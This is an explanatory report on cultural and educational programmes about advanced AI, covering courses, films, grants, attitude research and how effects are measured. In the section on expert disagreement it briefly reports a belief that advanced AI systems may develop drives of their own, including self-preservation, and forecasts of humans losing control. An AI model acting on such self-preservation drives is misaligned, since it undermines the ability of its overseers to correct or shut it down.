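# Long-range cultural and educational programmes on advanced AI: the evidence that they change how society thinks

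## What these programmes are and how evidence about them is gathered

Long-range cultural and educational programmes on advanced AI are courses, films, books, talks, online channels and artworks whose sponsors hope to change how people think about artificial intelligence, often over years or decades. "Advanced AI" means today's most capable systems and the more capable ones developers are trying to build. Governments, universities, foundations, campaign groups and AI companies run or fund these programmes. Some teach AI literacy, the knowledge and skills needed to understand, use and judge AI systems. Others deal with existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control.

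A sponsor can count sign-ups, tickets or views in an afternoon, but it takes a slower and more expensive study to find out whether anyone thinks differently a year later and whether the programme is the reason.

### The main kinds of programme

Elements of AI is the standard example of a mass course. The University of Helsinki and the Finnish company now called MinnaLearn opened it in spring 2018 as a free online introduction for people without higher mathematics or programming. Aschemann's *Elements of AI*, an entry on a European Union website about digital skills, says the six chapters take 30 to 60 hours. A student earns the certificate by completing at least 90% of the exercises, at least half of them successfully. Finland first aimed to teach 1% of its population, about 55,000 people. The course's home page, MinnaLearn and the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI*, now reports more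 than 2 million sign-ups.

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026 and later moved to the streaming service Peacock. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group whose co-founders appear in the film, uses its page *The AI Doc* to offer viewers a discussion guide and invite them to join a campaign called the Human Movement. Groups like this use a film to start a longer effort to recruit people.

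A book can also serve as a programme of this kind. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it they argue that AI far more capable than humans would wipe out humanity. They promoted the book with a speaking tour.

Campaigners now favour online video because creators already have the audiences that campaigners lack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while an episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. It also describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced creators, who had to devote 60% of their output in that time to AI's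 effects on society.

School lessons differ from all of these because the audience did not choose the subject. In 2023, the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing charity, and the laboratory Google DeepMind released Experience AI, which gives teachers free, ready-made lessons for pupils aged about 11 to 14.

Finally, sponsors commission fiction and art. The prize foundation XPRIZE runs a film contest, the Future Vision XPRIZE, with Google and the talent company Range Media Partners. The contest called for short films and three-minute trailers. The winner receives $2.5 million to turn the idea into a feature film, according to XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, offered five prizes of $10,000 for creative work explaining superintelligence and its dangers.

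### Who pays, and what they want

Some of these sponsors want opposite things. MinnaLearn and the University of Helsinki wanted people "to be empowered, not threatened" by AI. Their course also had an economic motive. Finland adopted an AI strategy in 2017 to stay competitive as China and the United States vied with each other, and Aschemann notes that other governments backed the course for a similar advantage. The film contest leans much further towards reassurance. Google asked for visions of an "optimistic, technology-forward future", and Fortune (2026) presented the prize as an attempt to change the narrative in a genre that tends towards dystopia. Industry money also pays for overtly political advertising. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI, an offshoot of a pro-AI political fund, was preparing a campaign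 for federal rather than state regulation.

The Future of Life Institute funds several efforts to raise concern about AI. Its media grants, described in its *Digital Media Accelerator*, go to people who make videos, podcasts and newsletters. In September 2026 the institute gave priority to three subjects: the industry's race to replace people, harmful incidents, and the loss of human control. A separate programme, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, pays for education and organising among unions, parents, religious groups and the general public. The institute also advertises directly. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced a campaign that began in five American states.

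Other funders describe their purpose as informing people or giving them a say. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, pays newsrooms to cover AI (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, its largest early grant went to AI Civics, a public education programme led by the research institute Data & Society, which begins with meetings in libraries. But Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) excludes projects mainly about the skills to use AI tools, while welcoming artists who confront "dominant narratives" about AI. The European AI & Society Fund's *New €2m Building Narrative Power funding and learning programme* similarly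 targets the technology industry's hold on how people talk about AI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists unrestricted grants to local services, arts groups and news outlets that are exploring how AI might help them, though recipients don't have to use AI.

The sums vary by a factor of more than a hundred.

| Programme | Sum | Use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI, whole initiative | $500 million over five years | Democracy, education, culture, labour, security | Humanity AI and its founders |
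| Humanity AI, first pooled grants, May 2026 | $8 million | Twelve organisations, including $3 million for AI Civics | Ford Foundation |
| Humanity AI, open call, September 2026 | $10 million | Community-led projects, $75,000 to $1 million each | Humanity AI |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 fund | $50 million | 163 local nonprofits | OpenAI Foundation |
| Tarbell Center | $10 million by the end of 2027 | Journalism on AI | Tani |
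| Protect What's Human | Up to $8 million | Campaign for AI regulation | Hardin |
| Multistakeholder Engagement | Up to $5 million | Education and grassroots organising | Future of Life Institute |
| Future Vision XPRIZE | $3.5 million | Optimistic films | Fortune |
| Building Narrative Power | €2 million | Grants of up to €150,000 for new ways of talking about AI | European AI & Society Fund |
| Digital Media Accelerator | $100,000 a month (planned) | Online creators | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

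The largest commitment, $500 million, is a poor guide to spending on culture. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* explains that the coalition's founders launched it on 14 October 2025 with a promise to make grants in one or more of five areas. They did not say how much each area would get, and several of the first grants went to policy research and legal advocacy. Money meant specifically to change how the public sees AI comes in smaller amounts, such as $250,000 from the Future of Life Institute for its *AI Narrative Project* (2026), which brings storytellers to the subject of AI safety, and £100,000 from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy for a film on the risks of advanced AI, recorded in *Nice Light AI Documentary*. At the bottom of the range, *Apply for an $8k documentary film grant* offers film-makers enough to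 research an idea.

The line between informing and persuading is also unclear. The Future of Life Institute gave $487,000 to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism for reporting on threats from AI. The grant notice, *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026), disclaims editorial control but lists public awareness and policy change as the ultimate goals.

### From exposure to decisions

Whatever their aims, these sponsors depend on a sequence of six steps. Someone comes across the programme (exposure), learns something from it (knowledge), judges AI differently (attitude), thinks about the issue more often (salience), and then acts, for example by writing to a representative or choosing a different career (behaviour). If enough people act, a parliament, company or school board may change its policies (decisions by institutions).

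An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, such as that AI is bad for society. It is easily confused with salience, which is how much the issue is on that person's mind. Someone can agree in a survey that AI might end civilisation but rarely think about it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships.

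Funders have their own versions of the chain. The European AI & Society Fund hopes that stories will move people from opinion to action and so put pressure on decision-makers. The Future of Life Institute argues that the chain breaks near the end, because the public is already worried but lawmakers underestimate the worry and so feel little need to act. If that is right, a campaign could succeed without changing public attitudes, by showing lawmakers what those attitudes already are. Conversely, a course can teach hundreds of thousands of people how a neural network learns without changing any later step in the chain.

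Most studies stop at the third link because researchers can measure knowledge and attitudes with a questionnaire minutes after a lesson or video. Relevant behaviour is rarer, and institutional decisions may come years later and have many other causes. Grant-makers do not always require stronger evidence. The call for the Multistakeholder Engagement grants asked applicants for evidence-based plans, timelines and measurable success, but not for a comparison with people the project had not reached, so an applicant could meet its terms by counting attendance.

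The results at each link also multiply together. A course that strongly changes the attitudes of people who finish it may have little effect on a country if few people finish, and may matter less than a programme with a weak effect on a very large audience. Results at one link therefore cannot substitute for results at later links.

### How researchers test for an effect

A claim that a programme caused a change is also a claim about what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so each study design is a way of estimating it.

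In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people or groups to the programme by chance. For example, they might show a film about AI risk to half of 2,000 volunteers and a film about gardening to the other half, the control group, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups were chosen by chance, they should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce is due to the film. In schools, researchers usually assign whole classes, since pupils talk to each other. The main weakness is that the results may not apply outside the experiment, because volunteers who are paid to watch a whole film differ from people at home, who can be distracted by their phones.

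In a before-and-after survey, the same people answer questions before and after a programme, usually without a control group. Such surveys are cheap, so organisers of talks and short courses like them. But people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk may already be changing their minds, and those who dislike it may leave before the second survey. Another problem is demand effects, where participants' answers change because they sense what the researchers hope to find. Someone who has just heard an hour of warnings can easily guess which answer the organisers would like. Experiments have this problem too, though giving the control group its own task can reduce it.

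A natural experiment is a study of a change that reached some people and not others because of chance or geography rather than their views. For example, hills might block a television signal from one valley but not the next. Such studies can follow real audiences over many years, which laboratory experiments cannot. Their findings are reliable only if who was reached really was unrelated to people's views.

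A panel is a group of people whom researchers survey repeatedly. It can show whether someone who grew worried in March is still worried in December. An ordinary poll draws a fresh sample each time, so it can show that a country's average opinion has changed, but not which people changed their minds or why.

Claims of credit and blame most easily go beyond the evidence when they rest on polls. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has blamed what he called "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. A poll showing that dislike cannot by itself establish its cause. In a June 2025 Pew Research survey cited by the Ford Foundation, half of American adults already felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, before either *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or *The AI Doc* had come out. Attribution, or showing how much of a change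 a programme caused, needs some comparison with people or places the programme did not reach.

### What an effect size is

Studies measure attitudes on different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit called an effect size (written d or g). It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. Unlike d, g includes a slight correction for small samples.

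Suppose viewers of a film rate their concern about AI at 5.4 on average on a seven-point scale, the control group averages 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1.6. Then

d = (5.4 − 5.0) / 1.6 = 0.25.

A study that found a difference of 6 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 24, would give the same 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, the average viewer is now more concerned than about 60% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. By psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though a small effect from a three-minute video may be worth more than a medium one from a 60-hour course.

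A larger sample makes the estimate more precise. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around 0.25 runs from just below zero to about 0.53, so the film may have had no effect. With 1,000 in each, it runs from about 0.16 to 0.34. Researchers can also question both groups again later to see whether the effect lasts. If the gap shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.2 after a month, persistence, the share of the immediate effect that remains, is 50%.

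## Why attitudes might change slowly, and whether there is time

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, use this example to ask how such a change happens. People who supported the ban may have changed their minds, or they may have died and been replaced by younger people who had never supported it, which sociologists call cohort replacement.

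If adults readily change their minds and the change lasts, the sponsor of a programme on advanced AI should talk to adults now. If they mostly do not, it may be better to teach the young and wait.

### The impressionable years

According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, people's attitudes are open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then much harder to change for the rest of their lives. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested it against the rival idea that people grow steadily more resistant as they age. They used American election studies from 1956–60, 1972–76 and 1980 that had questioned the same people more than once. They compared the stability of political attitudes across age groups, using a statistical model to separate real change from random error. The youngest adults changed most, and after that age Krosnick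 and Alwin found no steady rise in resistance. People aged 66 to 83 also gave less consistent answers, but they attributed this to more random error.

Young adults' attitudes might change more only because they have more new experiences, such as leaving home, starting work and meeting new people. In that case, a film should change a 50-year-old's attitudes as much as a 20-year-old's, provided both see it. Alternatively, young people may give new information more weight. *Opening "Openness to Change"* separates these explanations using the Watergate scandal, which made it possible to compare age groups with exposure held constant. Young adults were still more sensitive. That favours teaching the young, although Watergate was national news for two years and brought down a president, and few courses on AI are likely to get that much attention.

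### How settled adults are

Kiley and Vaisey set out two models of how an adult answers the same survey question year after year. In the active updating model, people start from their previous answer and adjust it for whatever has happened since, so a change lasts until something else changes their answer. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a baseline and drifts back to it after events push them away.

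Two surveys cannot distinguish these models, because a changed answer looks the same whether or not it will last. Three can. Between 2006 and 2014 the General Social Survey ran three panels, each of which questioned the same adults three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey took 183 measures from them, covering subjects such as race, abortion, public spending and religion, and predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

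predicted answer 3 = α + β × [φ × answer 2 + (1 − φ) × answer 1]

Here α is a constant and β reflects how predictable people's answers are. The important number is φ, the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. If people have a fixed baseline, both earlier answers predict it equally well and φ is 0.5. If changes last, the more recent one predicts better and φ rises towards 1.

One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three surveys, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all these changes were temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have given the new answer again in the third survey. 147 did, which is 18 more than expected and less than 1% of the sample. This undercounts lasting changes, because the expected half was calculated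 from all 257 people, including those whose change lasted. Correcting for this gives about 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample. Three-quarters of the other questions showed even less lasting change.

Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 measures, about 40%. On most measures they estimated that under 1% of adults had changed lastingly, and on none was the estimate above 5%. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the exercise with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysing each panel separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the active updating model in 16%, with the rest unclear. Only three questions, all about habits or possessions rather than opinions, pointed to lasting change in every panel: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home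 and going to a bar.

These data partly support the impressionable-years hypothesis. Of the 108 measures with some lasting change, only 22 showed a consistent difference by age. Young people changed more on 14 of those and less on eight. For political ideology and trust in other people, there was no evidence of lasting change after the age of 30. Many views on race, gender and civil liberties seem to have settled before 18, the survey's minimum age. If views about AI form the same way, a programme for university students may already be late.

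Gay rights were the main exception among adults. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting change, and not only among the young. In those years Barack Obama and other Democratic leaders came out in favour of gay marriage, some Republican leaders followed, and the issue was constantly in the news. Support for legalising marijuana also rose, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to younger cohorts replacing older ones. They conclude that adults can revise their views when an issue is very prominent and leaders change position. But the public can attend to only a few issues at once, so most issues never become prominent enough for this to happen.

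None of the 183 measures concerned AI, and there is good reason to think attitudes to AI might change differently. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ in the study, 0.95, in the panel where a new president took office between the first two surveys. In the panel that fell entirely under Obama, it was 0.57. People changed their answers for good because the question now referred to a different administration. "AI" likewise referred to something very different in 2022 than in 2026. Adults may therefore change their views of AI for good, but in response to the technology itself, whether or not they take a course or see a film about it.

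The method would also miss the effect of a mass campaign that made everyone slightly more worried by the same amount, because the shift would appear in the constant α and not in φ. The panels are also short. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six long-running panels, notes that the case for stability rests on short ones, while longer studies find that people change after major life transitions. Even so, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* describes low rates of lasting change in adulthood as the field's general conclusion. A sponsor should expect most adults to return to their earlier attitudes, and should ask for evidence before believing that a particular programme is an exception.

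### What cohort replacement can deliver

If adults are hard to move, the alternative is to change the views of those about to become adults. The effect on national opinion is easy to estimate. Suppose adult life lasts about 60 years, so that each year's new adults make up 1/60 of the adult population. A programme teaches half of them, and the teaching changes the view of one in ten for good. Each year national opinion then moves by

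1/60 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/1,200,

or about 0.08 percentage points. After ten years the total is 0.8 points, which an ordinary opinion poll could not detect. The full effect, after 60 years, is 5 points.

Stronger assumptions increase the estimated effect on adult opinion, but the effect also depends on the pupils' age. Experience AI, for instance, provides lessons for children aged about 11 to 14, who will not be adults for years. The table shows how much programmes that begin in 2027 would change adult opinion.

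| Programme | Points a year | By the start of 2030 | By the start of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches half of 18-year-olds, changes one in ten | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Teaches all 18-year-olds, changes one in ten | 0.17 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Teaches all 18-year-olds, changes one in three | 0.56 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| Teaches half of 13-year-olds, changes one in ten | 0.08 from 2032 | 0 | 0.7 |

These figures may overstate the programme's effect because they assume it never fades. The effects of persuasion often fade, and only studies that follow pupils into adulthood can show whether the effects of lessons last longer. The figures may also understate the effect, because they assume that pupils influence nobody else. They also leave out any change that would have happened without the programme. Younger people may already see AI differently from their grandparents. If so, cohort replacement will shift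 national opinion whatever schools do, and a sponsor would be wrong to take credit for the whole shift.

A campaign that permanently changed the view of one adult in a hundred would move national opinion by one percentage point, as much as 12 years of the basic school programme would, which weakens the case for waiting. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that changing that many views permanently would be difficult, since the changes they measured had every possible cause and partly cancelled out. Even so, teaching the young may be more reliable without being faster.

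### Future leaders and general reasoning

Some sponsors would rather influence a small group of people who will later hold power. Suppose 1,000 people hold the posts that decide a country's AI policy, and a fellowship trains 50 students a year. If one in ten fellows eventually takes one of those posts, ten years of the fellowship will fill 50 of them. If the training changed the views of one in ten, as in the school example, it will have changed the views of five of the 1,000 people, or 0.5 percentage points. That is not far from the school programme's 0.8 points, but it requires training only 500 students instead of half a generation.

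This plan's weakness is that students may need decades to reach senior posts. The plan is also hard to evaluate, because people who apply for a fellowship on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. A fellow who becomes a minister and regulates AI might have done the same without the fellowship.

A more indirect approach is to improve how people reason and leave the conclusions to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for this in a March 2009 blog post, *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, using religion as the example. Yudkowsky regards religion as a symptom of wider failures of reasoning, and compared removing it to taking a suffocated canary out of a coal mine while leaving the gas. Yudkowsky therefore asked what one could teach, without ever mentioning religion, that would raise the general standard of reasoning so far that religion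 would not survive. Applied to AI, this would mean teaching people to weigh evidence and judge forecasts without mentioning AI.

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues that what matters most is the path our descendants take over millions of years or more, and distinguishes "broad" from "targeted" attempts to influence it. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, quotes the definitions: broad interventions "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects", while targeted ones aim at more specific effects. In a talk the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead described the choice as between preparing for particular pivotal challenges and improving humanity's capacity to deal with whatever comes. A film calling for a treaty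 on superintelligence is targeted, a school course in weighing evidence is broad, and AI literacy lies somewhere between.

According to the EA Forum, the usual argument for broad interventions is that they seem to have a better historical record. People in the past could rarely foresee which specific problems would matter, but literacy and science helped with most of them. That argument is weaker for AI, because the problem is already known and the benefits of education have historically taken generations to arrive. Sponsors also cannot control what people conclude once they reason better. Someone who learns to judge forecasts well might become more or less worried about AI.

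### The objection that slow programmes arrive too late

All of this takes time, and many people who follow AI closely doubt that much is left. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. Earlier in the year, Patel would have guessed at least the better part of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) attributes much of this change to AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Patel argues that AI will soon be able to do AI research too, because that research consists largely of well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that AI will then speed up its own development.

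Forecasters disagree widely about how soon advanced AI will arrive. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance of an "intelligence explosion" that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put that chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself many times over on a fixed stock of computing hardware. Erdil thinks the evidence does not yet show that it can. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is closer to Kokotajlo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government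 within a year.

The table above suggests that these dates leave slow programmes little time to work. If Patel is right, teaching half of each year's 18-year-olds will have moved national opinion by only a quarter of a point when AI overtakes the experts, and lessons for 13-year-olds will have had no effect on adult opinion. By Erdil's later median date, teaching the 18-year-olds will still have moved opinion by only about one point.

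One reply is that nobody knows the date. Patel devoted a further episode, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), to critics of the 2030 forecast, including a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress described. Erdil, whose median is 2040, thinks a later date is as likely as an earlier one. Someone who shares that view has good reason to start slow work now, because it cannot be rushed later. But this argument supports strong programmes much more than weak ones. The basic school programme needs 30 years to move opinion by 2.5 points, so it would achieve little even if full automation took until the 2050s.

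Defenders of long-range work can also reply that institutions will go on making decisions after powerful AI arrives. *How to Make the Future Better* gives the example of outer space. A country or company with a temporary technological lead could turn it into permanent dominance by seizing resources in the solar system, so it may be wise to delay large-scale extraction and settlement to keep options open. If governments did so, people now at school would have a say in some very large choices. But *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that this century might lock in values, institutions and the distribution of resources indefinitely, and Kokotajlo expects that humans will probably lose control within a few years unless AI companies slow down substantially. The defenders' reply therefore works only if the early decisions go tolerably well, and slow programmes can do little to influence those decisions.

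A sponsor can also reach elites sooner, by briefing a few hundred legislators and officials in months instead of waiting for students to replace them. Gay rights offer some encouragement, since leaders changed position and many adults made lasting changes to their views within the same few years, though the timing alone cannot show which group influenced the other. Reaching elites directly is the most practical of the replies, but making it largely concedes the objection, because it supports spending money on decision-makers now and gives no reason to expect a 30-year curriculum to help in time.

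### Do people disagree because they lack facts?

The calculations above assume that teaching changes some people's views. Science communication researchers have argued for decades about whether it does. Critics object to the "deficit model", the assumption that people resist a technology because they do not understand it and would agree with the experts if they knew more. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested this idea using 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. Most of the surveys' knowledge questions were true-or-false textbook items, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria.

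Allum and colleagues found that people who knew more science had slightly more favourable attitudes to science in general, after allowing for other differences between them. The link varied little between countries but much more between technologies. Earlier British work they review found that people with more scientific knowledge were less favourable to research on human embryos. Another study found that well-informed people held both the most positive and the most negative views of agricultural biotechnology, so knowledge may strengthen opinions without pushing them in one direction. All these results are correlations, so they cannot show that teaching someone more science would change that person's attitude, since people who like science may learn more of it.

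Critics add that trust in scientists, regulators and companies may matter more than facts, and that many disputes are about values. Many scientists still rely on the deficit model. *The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016) suggests that this is because scientific training leads them to expect the public to process information rationally too.

Few researchers defend the model in its simple form, but several think the criticism has gone too far. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, found that knowledge clearly matters to attitudes, though in a more complicated way than the model implies. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research*, accept the critique of experts' common assumptions about the public but think the polemic confused matters. Nerlich (2017) asks who ever held the model and what evidence critics had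 for attributing it to them.

Besley and Yeo offer the most useful defence for people who run AI programmes in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think It Is*. They argue that the evidence shows only a weak link between textbook knowledge and favourable attitudes to science. They say other kinds of information can change beliefs and feelings, even when a film or lecture delivers it one way, such as information about risks and benefits, what other people do or approve of, whether the audience can do anything about the problem, and whether the people in charge deserve trust.

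Programmes on AI have an extra difficulty because experts disagree, and so do sponsors. The makers of Elements of AI hoped that understanding would make people less afraid, while campaigners on existential risk expect people who understand AI to become more worried. Both rely on a version of the deficit model but predict opposite effects. If Besley and Yeo are right, explaining how a neural network learns will probably not shift attitudes much in either direction. A film about who controls the leading AI companies, what could go wrong and what viewers can do about it has a better chance of changing minds.

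## What counts as better thinking about AI, and how it is measured

A film or course can change how people think about AI without making their views more accurate, so evaluators have to decide what counts as an improvement. The table lists four possible standards.

| Standard | What success looks like | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | People know more about what AI systems are and how they work | A test with right answers |
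| Calibrated beliefs | People's confidence matches how often they turn out to be right | Forecasts scored against events |
| Level of concern | People worry more (or less, if the sponsor wants to reassure them) | An attitude scale or poll question |
| Policy support | More people back a particular measure, such as a treaty | A poll question or petition |

A person's beliefs are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the person expects, so that, for example, about a fifth of the things they consider 20% likely happen. Researchers can collect forecasts and later score them by the squared gap between forecast and outcome, with lower scores being better. Someone who gives a new AI law a 70% chance of passing this year scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to use the result, so evaluators have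 to ask about nearer events and hope that people who judge those well also judge the risk of extinction well.

A programme can meet one standard and fail another. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews the available tests and questionnaires, including one that Klein-Avraham and colleagues gave to 800 internet users in Israel. People who knew more about how to judge AI's output, and about AI's effects on society, trusted generative AI less. This is only a correlation, but if a course increased that knowledge and reduced trust as a result, it would succeed as teaching and fail by the standard of a sponsor who wanted the public to trust AI.

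People's level of concern about AI also doesn't always match their support for restricting it. Someone who believes that AI could end civilisation may still oppose a national pause because other countries would carry on, while someone who dismisses that danger may want strict rules because of fraud or job losses.

### Why concern is a poor stand-in for accuracy

Campaigns on AI risk often treat rising concern as success, even though experts disagree about how much concern the risk deserves. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found two clusters of belief. One is that AI is a tool people can switch off if it misbehaves, and the other is that advanced systems will develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. Among the experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77%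 agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Field notes that individual researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy).

Suppose a survey finds that a film raised a typical viewer's estimate of the chance of extinction from 15% to 30%. The viewer has become more concerned, but the survey doesn't show whether the new estimate is more accurate. It is if the true chance is 60%, but not if the true chance is 5%.

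Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about AI safety research. In the survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. This does not establish that knowledge causes concern, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the safety literature, and Field recruited most of the survey's safety researchers through a single fellowship. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that members of the public who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it but can be more worried about certain risks.

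A much larger survey seems to point the other way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in mid-2024. Asked in an open question for the one thing that worried them most, only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, and 9% named misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues regard this as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives. However, a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance might still name misinformation, because it is happening now. The response rate was also under 8%, and AI has advanced a great deal since the survey closed.

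Specialists in AI risk are not a neutral benchmark either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which consulted 272 of them, cautions that they have no track record as forecasters and that those who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

### Attitude scales

Researchers usually measure general attitudes by combining responses to many statements, because the wording of any single question can distort the result. Schepman and Rodway (2022) confirmed in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* that their scale measures two attitudes, one positive and one negative. Its negative statements include "Artificial Intelligence might take control of people" and "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister".

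*Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* describes how the scale is scored. Respondents rate 12 positive and eight negative statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers reverse the scores on the negative statements, so a high score on either part means a favourable view of AI. Schepman and Rodway advise against combining the two parts into a single total. Suppose, for example, that a film makes viewers both more excited about AI's benefits and more afraid of its dangers. Their positive average rises from 3.4 to 3.8, and their reversed negative average falls from 3.0 to 2.6. The mean of the two stays at 3.2, hiding both changes. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2026), which introduces a ten-item version, stresses that a general scale needs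 to capture such mixed feelings because they are common.

The negative statements also cover different complaints, including spying, errors, unethical organisations and loss of control. A film about surveillance could lower the score as much as a film about extinction. Schepman and Rodway found that people who distrusted corporations had more negative attitudes to AI, so the score might also change because people see technology companies differently.

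There is less research on attitudes to advanced AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that the empirical ones hardly ever covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It also found that researchers often use "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although someone can use a chatbot every day without trusting it.

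### Self-rated knowledge and tested knowledge

Some AI literacy scales ask people to rate themselves, for example by saying how far they agree that "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". Others are tests with right answers. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds to 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan. In one test question, the teachers had to choose which of four tasks related to a video game best suited a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming new character designs.

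People's ratings of their own AI knowledge were at most weakly correlated with their test scores, which suggests that they judge their own knowledge poorly. A correlation (r) of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship. Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of self-rating with three parts of the test and found correlations between 0.07 and 0.24. Verí pooled three other studies, with 2,765 participants in total, and found r = 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. At that correlation, self-ratings accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. By comparison, one of the tests in those studies had a correlation of 0.58 with another test of AI knowledge.

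The pooled figure is imprecise. All three studies came from one research programme, and the largest carries 77% of the weight even though two of its reported numbers are inconsistent with each other. Still, the highest of the three correlations was 0.21, so none of the studies supports using self-ratings in place of a test.

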